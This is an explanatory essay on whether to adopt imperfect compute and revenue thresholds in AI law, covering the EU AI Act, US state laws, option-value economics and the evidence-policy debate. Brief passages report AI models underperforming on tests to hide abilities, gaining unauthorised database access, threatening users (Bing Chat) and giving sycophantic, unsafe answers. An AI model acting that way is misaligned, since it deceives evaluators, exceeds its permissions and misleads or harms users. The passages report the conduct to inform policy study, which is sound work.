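# Whether imperfect early AI thresholds are better than waiting for validated measures

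## What AI thresholds are and which ones are in force

Laws and company policies on advanced AI use thresholds, most often an amount of computing power, to decide which models or developers have extra safety duties. No one has shown that these thresholds track danger well. Is it better to adopt them early anyway, or to wait for measures backed by evidence?

A threshold is a set level of some measured quantity, and crossing it subjects a model or its developer to extra duties. It is hard to write an AI safety law without one. Suppose a legislature wants developers to check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and to publish what they find. Thousands of companies, universities and hobbyists train AI models, and nearly all of those models do things like sort photographs or forecast supermarket sales. Applying the duty to every developer would be expensive and would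 overwhelm the agency that has to read the reports. The statute therefore needs a rule for which developers the duty covers, ideally one that developers can apply to themselves before starting work.

California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, that legislation should track the "frontier", meaning the most capable models of the day, "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), on AGORA, a database of AI laws.

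### Counting training compute

Most of the thresholds now in law rest on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and very large values. This total is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers advertise, which is measured in operations per second. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that never became law, used both. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a computing cluster as machines with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, and sets its main threshold for models at a total of 10^26 operations. A cluster of exactly that size, running at top speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days,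 to reach that total.

Nobody counts the operations one by one. The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the chunks of text, each a word or part of one, that it learns from). The 6 comes from what happens to each parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much again. Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and then N counts only the part in use.

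Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just over the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of the 10^26 that American states use. The model would need roughly 1.7 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 on the same amount of text.

The European Commission's guidance uses the same formula. In one example, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission puts a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, it estimates compute from hardware use, and puts 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, so this figure implies that the chips ran at about half their peak. *Training Compute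 Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended that developers report both estimates, because a large gap between them would suggest that something in the declaration is wrong.

The formula covers the main stage of training, called pre-training. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward signal adjusts it. SB 53 counts all of that compute towards its total. The EU's definition includes activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, and Erben and colleagues warned that no standard method exists for adding these up across different designs. They cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after pre-training. With the same split, a model at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP after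 pre-training would finish above 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold.

### Proxies and their errors

Legislators care about harm, and they use training compute as a measurable proxy for it. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. No one can measure that risk directly, but a developer can calculate in advance how many operations training will take, which is a good part of why lawmakers chose compute.

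The link between compute and harm has two parts, one from compute to capability and one from capability to harm. Erben and colleagues found good evidence that more compute goes with better general performance, though compute predicts performance on any individual task less well. They described the link from capability to systemic risk as "poorly understood".

A threshold on a proxy can miss a dangerous model that falls below it or raise a false alarm over a harmless model above it. For example, a compute threshold could miss a small model trained on viral genomes. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 tried to cover that case. Its general threshold was 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. California's legislators also expected misses, acknowledging in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies,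 or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP draws the most complaints about false alarms. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025, from 12 developers, beginning with GPT-4 in March 2023. Far fewer are above 10^26. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26, arguing that the current one now covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. This would reduce false alarms but would also miss any dangerous model between the two thresholds. It also wouldn't solve the problem for long, because training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by the figures Erben and colleagues use. At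 that rate, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half.

Nobody can measure the sensitivity of the 10^25 or 10^26 threshold, meaning the share of dangerous models it catches. That would require an agreed list of dangerous models, and if regulators had one, they would not need the threshold as a proxy.

### Compute, capability or the company

A compute threshold is set on the amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is set on what a model can do, such as giving real help with a cyberattack. It is more directly related to the danger, but a developer can't test for it until a model exists, and the result is only as reliable as the tests. An entity-based trigger is set on the developer, for instance on its revenue or research spending. Anyone with the developer's accounts can check it, but it provides no information about any particular model.

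The laws in California, New York and Illinois combine these kinds of threshold. Compute determines whether a company is a "frontier developer", and revenue determines whether it is a "large" one with heavier duties (more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates). A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could therefore train a model with well over 10^26 operations and have only the lighter duties. SB 1047 also had a $100 million threshold, but it applied to the cost of training the model, so it was a test of the model rather than the company.

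### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | What a developer over the line must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training activity, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption of systemic risk | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2, 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2, 2026 |
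| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Have a safety protocol and a shutdown capability before training; undergo yearly audits; hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; if large, also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 1, 2026 |
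| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours; if large, also register with the state | Applies from January 1, 2027; registration is open |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as SB 53 | Much the same as New York; if large, also pay for a yearly independent audit | Applies from January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

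The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, those that can do many kinds of task, and places heavier duties on those with systemic risk. A model falls in that class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. It can then contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25. The Act can therefore correct the threshold both when it captures a model it shouldn't and when it misses one it should capture, but only if someone notices the error and has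 the evidence.

Commission guidelines of July 2025 also set a lower threshold, which Rijo explains: a model counts as general-purpose if it used more than 10^23 FLOP and generates text, images or video. Providers of such models must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models in the systemic-risk class must also take measures against cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to the Commission's list in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

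The EU has delayed parts of its AI Act, but not the chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2, 2025, according to the timeline in the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission could not fine anyone under that chapter for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the rules on "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or inside regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards those rules rely on were not ready, because the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The general-purpose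 rules, which include a numerical threshold, took effect without such standards. The Commission had not even requested any for these models by October 2026, and it refers providers to a code of practice instead.

In the United States, the only binding thresholds are in state law. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI statute by September 2026, though all three states will accept compliance with certain equivalent federal standards if any are adopted (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

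SB 1047 and SB 53 both use the figure of 10^26 but attach very different requirements to it. Under SB 1047, which was hard fought and never became law, a developer would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely before starting to train it. The developer also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage of certain kinds, or something comparably grave. SB 53 has no such ban on release. It requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the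 risks from models that they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million.

The choice between acting early and waiting depends partly on how much a false alarm burdens developers, and that depends on what the law requires of models above the threshold. Under SB 53, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork. SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol and a yearly audit, and would have exposed the developer to some legal risk over the decision to release. A threshold of 10^26 operations could therefore be too crude for one of these laws but not for the other.

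New York and Illinois copied California's thresholds, so all three states use the same two numbers to determine who is covered. The duties vary, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended one on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that names their main owners, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the new oversight office. Fines go up to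 $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

None of this is binding yet, although some November headlines described the law as already taking effect. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Developers have until January 1, 2027 to register.

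Illinois followed in July 2026 and is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial interest in the company, and publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, but does not have to judge whether the model is dangerous. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first.

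The California Department of Technology must also recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether the legislature should update the state's figures.

### Developers' own thresholds

AI developers use capability thresholds in their safety policies. They test a new model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards if it reaches a level they defined in advance. Rijo describes the main examples. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defines AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. That August, OpenAI rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology. Google DeepMind has five Critical Capability Levels.

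The state laws build on these policies. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts all require large developers to state, in their published frameworks, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Compute and revenue determine which companies must have these capability thresholds, but the laws let each company choose its own.

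## When it pays to wait for better information

A legislature that distrusts the available thresholds can adopt one anyway or wait for a validated measure, meaning one that evidence shows to track the danger. Developers may release dangerous models under no extra duties while it waits, but if it acts now, it may adopt a rule that turns out to be wrong and is hard to repeal. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly for land and pollution, and their reasoning explains much about when delay makes sense.

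### The value of keeping an option open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision to build on wild land before anyone knows what the land would be worth if left alone. Claude Henry published much the same result that year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to two periods, present and future. In this version, development is permanent, and the owner learns the value of the wild land at the start of the second period.

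Write B₁ for the benefit in the present and B₂ for the benefit in the future. A 1 means developed, a 0 means wild, and θ stands for whatever the owner doesn't know yet. Developing now is worth

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

where E[ ] is the expected value, the average over all the possibilities weighted by how likely they are. Leaving the land wild for now is worth

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

because the owner can find out θ and then pick the better use. An analyst who ignores the chance to learn would average each use separately and pick the higher average:

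B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

This last figure cannot exceed the one before it, because choosing after seeing the better information is at least as good as choosing without it. The difference between them is the option value, and an analyst who leaves it out will build too soon.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument for business investment in a 1994 book, and Fisher shows that the two models are mathematically the same. In an example like theirs, with invented numbers, a factory costs $1,500 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 this year, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 5% discount rate, building now has an expected profit of $600, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But a firm that waits a year can choose to build only if the price rises, which increases its expected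 profit to about $786 in today's money. Waiting is worth about $186 more, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

The argument for waiting holds only if the step is hard to undo and better information will arrive. A firm that could sell its factory back at full price would have no reason to hesitate. Fisher states that postponing has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting, and *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. So expecting to know more later is a weak reason to postpone an AI threshold unless somebody is building and testing the better measure.

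### Harm can be permanent too

The effects of doing nothing can also be hard to undo. The model in Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) includes both kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on a pollution policy can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but some of the damage from pollution is permanent, which favours acting.

In Pindyck's example, a government can pay $2 billion to end a source of pollution that emits 300,000 tons a year. Each ton is expected to do $20 of damage for every year it remains in the environment, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears annually. In ten years the government will learn whether the damage is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. The discount rate is 4%. Acting now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, because it prevents $2.5 billion of damage for $2 billion. But waiting ten years is worth $87 million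 more, because there is a 50% chance that the damage is low and the government never needs to spend the money.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the pollution disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, so that the damage lasts longer, acting at once is better than waiting by $162 million. Acting at once is also better, by $98 million, if the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost by cancelling it after ten years. AI laws differ widely in what they require, and so in how much of their cost can be avoided by repeal. Most of the cost of a reporting duty falls in the year of the report, so a legislature that repeals the duty avoids the later costs.

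Greater uncertainty favours waiting in this model. When Pindyck widens the possible damage to $0 or $40 a ton, keeping the average at $20, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. The wider spread makes the good outcome better, so the government would have more reason to regret spending $2 billion if that outcome occurred. If the government can recover 90% of the cost, the wider spread makes no difference. By this reasoning, AI's enormous range of possible outcomes is not in itself a reason to regulate early, though people sometimes argue that it is. They need to show that the expected harm is large, that the harm would last, or that the rule would be cheap to reverse.

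Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe cases in which only acting now preserves the ability to change course later. Pollution can drive the trout out of a lake, and another fish may then replace them permanently, even after the water is clean. If a government controls the pollution and later finds the lake was safe, it can let the pollution resume, but if it waits and finds the lake was in danger, it can't bring back the trout. AI has at least one close parallel, since nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once a developer publishes them.

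Fisher and Hanemann also explicitly assume that information arrives at the same pace whatever the government does, either with time or through a separate research programme. That is reasonable for lakes but doubtful for AI thresholds, because a law that makes developers report test results and incidents gives officials information they might never get by waiting. Part of the value of learning then becomes a reason to act rather than to wait.

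### Collingridge's dilemma

The widget firm can build next year at this year's price. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that societies rarely have this option with technology. Early on, people can change a technology's course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, quotes his best-known line, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

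A rising investment cost can eliminate the value of waiting. If the factory in the example cost $3,000 next year instead of $1,500, the firm's expected profit from waiting would be about $71, so it should build now for an expected profit of $600.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience and concludes that it is real but seldom insurmountable. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and later reduced their emissions. Civil aviation and nuclear power became very safe partly because their risks are concentrated in a limited number of facilities run by competent organisations, and because engineers could build in several layers of protection. The harder cases include technologies with broad, poorly defined capabilities and risks that work through newly discovered mechanisms.

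General-purpose AI looks like one of the harder cases, although so few developers train the largest models that it is somewhat like nuclear power. The article also counts letting the harm grow and then catching up as a success only if nature tolerates the delay without a sudden collapse.

Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended decisions that people can reverse, correct and adapt once they learn more. That advice applies to regulations as much as to technologies. A legislature that follows it could adopt a crude threshold early, provided it can repeal the threshold later.

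### The evidence dilemma

In AI policy, this problem is usually called the evidence dilemma. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, explains that policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put the danger of waiting more strongly, warning that if capabilities leap suddenly, delay could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all.

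Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why the evidence is slow to arrive. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Tests before release poorly predict what happens afterwards. In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores hardly changed. Some models also perform worse in tests than elsewhere, which could hide a dangerous ability. Developers also keep much of the relevant information private, including their training data and internal test results.

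Researchers may well build better tests over the next few years, but waiting won't give companies any more reason to publish internal results they prefer to keep private. A legislature that waits for those results could wait indefinitely.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, restates the dilemma and adds that several risks have stopped being hypothetical in the past year. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. So information about cybersecurity risks did arrive, some of it through incidents. Learning from incidents is probably acceptable for software flaws, but it isn't for engineered pandemics.

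The Carnegie report presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. In its account, the state makes companies disclose information now partly to learn what it should do later.

### The argument over evidence-based policy

The dispute became heated in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047. In his veto message, Governor Newsom wrote that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, observed that many of those calling for evidence-based policy opposed the bill and doubted that AI would ever pose catastrophic risks.

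*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a statement by 17 researchers, made a more careful version of this argument. The researchers wanted a "high evidentiary standard" for policy that commits a government heavily. The version on the website of Stanford RegLab, a research group on law and public policy, warns that significant legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risks it addresses. The researchers also asked for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible.

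The argument for waiting is close to the argument for option value, and it is strongest against expensive rules. Suppose a legislature requires elaborate safeguards to stop chatbots from helping people make biological weapons, then learns that the hard part is laboratory work, which a chatbot does little to make easier. Developers will already have spent the money, and the state will have given the issue attention that could have gone to a more serious risk.

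Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before acting makes the evidence harder to get. One of their examples is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies also have a legal motive to keep quiet, because lawyers warn that a written record of a known danger can lose them a lawsuit. A clean record also proves little about rare disasters, since the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

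Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing understanding.

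Casper and colleagues concede that thresholds based on compute and cost can be poor proxies for risk. But if crossing the threshold only requires a developer to register its model, the worst outcome is that some companies do more paperwork than the legislature intended, a harm Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible". They list 15 measures that produce evidence, including registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, as of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

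They also question motives, comparing calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's and pointing out that five of the statement's 17 signatories had links to AI or data companies that it didn't list. Readers should know about those links, but the links don't weaken the argument about expensive rules.

Casper and colleagues respond well to the claim that early thresholds are too burdensome, but their reply does less to address the worry about lock-in. To the objection that mild rules lead to strict ones, they answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is a fair answer to a company that fears stricter regulation, but it doesn't help someone who fears that a threshold of 10^26 operations will stay on the books through inertia after a better one is available. A single law can also combine process rules with substantive ones. SB 1047 used one pair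 of thresholds to trigger both yearly audits, which are a process requirement, and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, which is a substantive one.

The two sides have since moved closer together. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, says that policy must help generate evidence as well as follow it, and treats disagreement among experts as a reason to speed that work up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a study Newsom commissioned, counts modelling, simulation and historical cases as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened. It recommends that companies publish information about their systems and describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools". It also warns that early choices can shape policy for a long time,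 and advises lawmakers to make sure they can replace a threshold's metric as well as change its value. Hardly anyone in this debate now objects to disclosure, but there is still disagreement about how much proof the heavier duties need.

### A worked example

It helps to put numbers on the choice. All the figures in this example are invented.

A validated measure is three years away. In the meantime, a crude compute threshold would be worth $100 million a year, counting the harm it prevents minus what it costs developers and the state. Adopting it also risks lock-in and political backlash, each of which costs $200 million in expectation. Waiting is the baseline, at zero. Leaving out discounting, acting now is worth

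3 × $100m − $200m − $200m = −$100m

so the legislature should wait.

Now suppose that the reports developers file under the crude threshold help researchers finish the validated measure a year early, and that this measure is worth $400 million a year. The crude threshold runs for two years and the better one takes over for the third:

2 × $100m + 1 × $400m − $200m − $200m = +$200m

Acting now is better, because the extra year of the validated measure adds $300 million, the difference in value between the two thresholds. But acting now could also delay the validated measure. If politicians decided that the crude threshold had solved the problem and stopped funding the research, and the validated measure came a year late, acting now would lose $400 million.

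In general, the gain from acting is

cT + (v − c)k − L − P

where c is the yearly value of the crude threshold, v is the yearly value of the validated one, T is the wait in years if nobody acts, and k is the number of years by which acting shortens it. L and P are the expected costs of lock-in and backlash.

Many different assumptions could produce the $200 million figures. If each year of delay costs $300 million, a one-in-three chance that the crude threshold stays in place for two years after the better one arrives has an expected cost of $200 million. A 10% chance that angry opponents block the validated threshold for five years has the same expected cost if each year of delay costs $400 million.

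The yearly value of the crude threshold depends on the share of dangerous models it catches. Suppose the extra duties would prevent $500 million of harm a year if they applied to every dangerous model, and cost $150 million a year to run. If all dangerous models are equally harmful, a threshold that catches half of them prevents $250 million of harm, for a net benefit of $100 million. A threshold that catches 30% prevents $150 million of harm, which only covers the running costs. False alarms add to those costs.

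This is also the least certain part of the calculation, because much of the harm may come from rare disasters. Cutting the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points would be worth $100 million a year, but the change would be too small to detect in incident records.

The result depends on five quantities. The table starts from the version of the example in which acting produces no learning and loses $100 million. The last column gives the value each quantity would need for acting to break even if the other four stayed the same.

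| Quantity | In the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the share of dangerous models that the crude threshold catches | 50% | About 57% |
| Length of the wait for a validated measure | 3 years | 4 years |
| Learning from acting: how much sooner the validated measure arrives | No sooner | 4 months sooner |
| Lock-in: the expected cost of keeping the crude threshold too long | $200 million | $100 million |
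| Political cost: the expected cost of backlash | $200 million | $100 million |

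## The argument that compute was only meant as a first filter

In the worked example, a crude threshold that catches too few dangerous models loses money even without counting lock-in or backlash. Defenders of compute thresholds often reply that critics expect too much of these thresholds. They say a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP was only meant to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not to measure danger.

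*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest version of this defence. The argument is better than the slogan "only a filter" makes it sound, and readers can check its premises one at a time.

### Heim and Koessler's premises

The first premise is that compute correlates with capability. Models trained with more compute have a lower loss, which is the error they make when predicting text. Researchers have measured this relationship in detail and call the resulting formulas scaling laws. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier, because people can misuse them for worse things and will rely on them in more important settings. The links from loss to capability and from capability to risk are looser, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is therefore only a "very crude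 proxy for risk".

A chain like this weakens quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.9 between compute and loss (ignoring the sign), 0.7 between loss and capability, and 0.5 between capability and risk. If the relationships are linear and nothing else connects these quantities, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.32. That is high enough to help sort a large number of models, but too low for judging any one of them.

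The argument also has practical premises. Because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, a regulator can ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. Compute is also easy to calculate, and outsiders can check it. Cloud companies know how much computing their customers use, so they can verify a total without seeing the training data or the model's design.

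Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. Compute also tracks cost. At the 2024 rental prices they assume, the computing for a 10^25 model cost about $7 million and for a 10^26 model about $70 million, so a high threshold does not affect most start-ups and universities.

They then compare compute with the alternatives. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal, but the methods are immature. Capability tests can't be run until a model exists, and a developer can choose favorable ones or train a model to do badly on them. There is no agreed way to calculate "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for improvements in algorithms.

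Under this argument, a crude measure should trigger duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, and a better measure can justify expensive ones. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold should therefore have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would let compute alone trigger some precautions, such as strong security, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. They cite similar arrangements elsewhere, including at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which does a thorough risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

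*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, makes a legal version of the argument. It also concludes that a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", provided that the law includes a way to update it. It warns that legal definitions of new technology have in the past become useless or even counterproductive because they were updated too slowly. Congress could, for example, let an agency change the figure first and take public comments afterwards. The article also suggests that, even without a legal threshold, courts could treat training compute as one sign that a developer should have foreseen harm.

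Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047, argues that without compute as a first filter, regulators would have to demand costly tests of every new model. That would mean thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly don't pose the risks being tested for, and many start-ups couldn't afford the tests.

### What a filter must do well

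False alarms are tolerable in a filter that comes before a careful test, because the test will clear them. Misses must be rare, though, because nobody tests the models the filter lets through.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers release 40 new models in a year and 8 are dangerous, but nobody knows which. A compute threshold flags 12 models, 6 of them dangerous. Its sensitivity is 75% (6 of 8), and half of the models it flags are false positives. This is a decent filter because testers have 12 models to examine instead of 40, and a random 12 would include only 2.4 dangerous ones on average.

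Now suppose better algorithms let developers build 4 of those 6 dangerous models with less compute, so that they fall below the threshold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold | 12 | 8 |
| Dangerous models caught | 6 | 2 |
| Dangerous models missed | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 25% |

The threshold now does only slightly better than picking models at random. Eight models picked at random would include 1.6 dangerous ones on average, and the eight above the threshold include 2.

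Better tests at the second stage don't help with this. If a test recognises a share *t* of the dangerous models it examines, and the filter has sensitivity *s*, the two stages together catch

*s* × *t*

of all dangerous models. With a test that recognises 80% of them, the total falls from 60% to 20%. A perfect test would only raise the second figure to 25%.

In the cost example from the previous section, a threshold with 75% sensitivity has a net benefit of $225 million a year. At 25% sensitivity, it prevents $125 million of harm, which is $25 million less than the duties cost. So it matters a good deal whether the threshold's sensitivity is falling, and how fast.

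A regulator can recover the lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but this also brings in more false positives. If 10 harmless models come into scope along with the 4 dangerous ones, testers have 22 models to examine, 16 of them harmless. That may well be acceptable when crossing the threshold only triggers a test or a form, but it would be much harder to accept if it led straight to a ban.

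*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in about two and a half years. Heim and Koessler recognized that thresholds would become outdated and recommended that officials consider whether to update them at least every couple of months. They didn't think officials would always need to lower a threshold, since society may get better at coping with a given capability, and evidence may show that some models are safe.

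### Hooker's critique

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, disputes the first premise. Hooker argues that the thresholds governments have adopted will probably fail to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast.

Much of the evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among those with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily outperforms the older Falcon model, which has 180 billion parameters. Cleaner training data, better training methods and new designs all contribute to these improvements.

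Compute fell by less than the parameter count, though. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about four times as much text, so it used roughly a fifth of Falcon's compute by the 6 × N × D formula. A fivefold reduction is still enough to take a model from well above a threshold to well below it.

Hooker also complains that none of the policies explains why its threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26. Scaling laws offer little help, because they predict loss rather than the appearance of particular abilities. The lower threshold for biology in President Biden's executive order illustrates both kinds of error. One protein model exceeded it sixfold without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors, while a developer could avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

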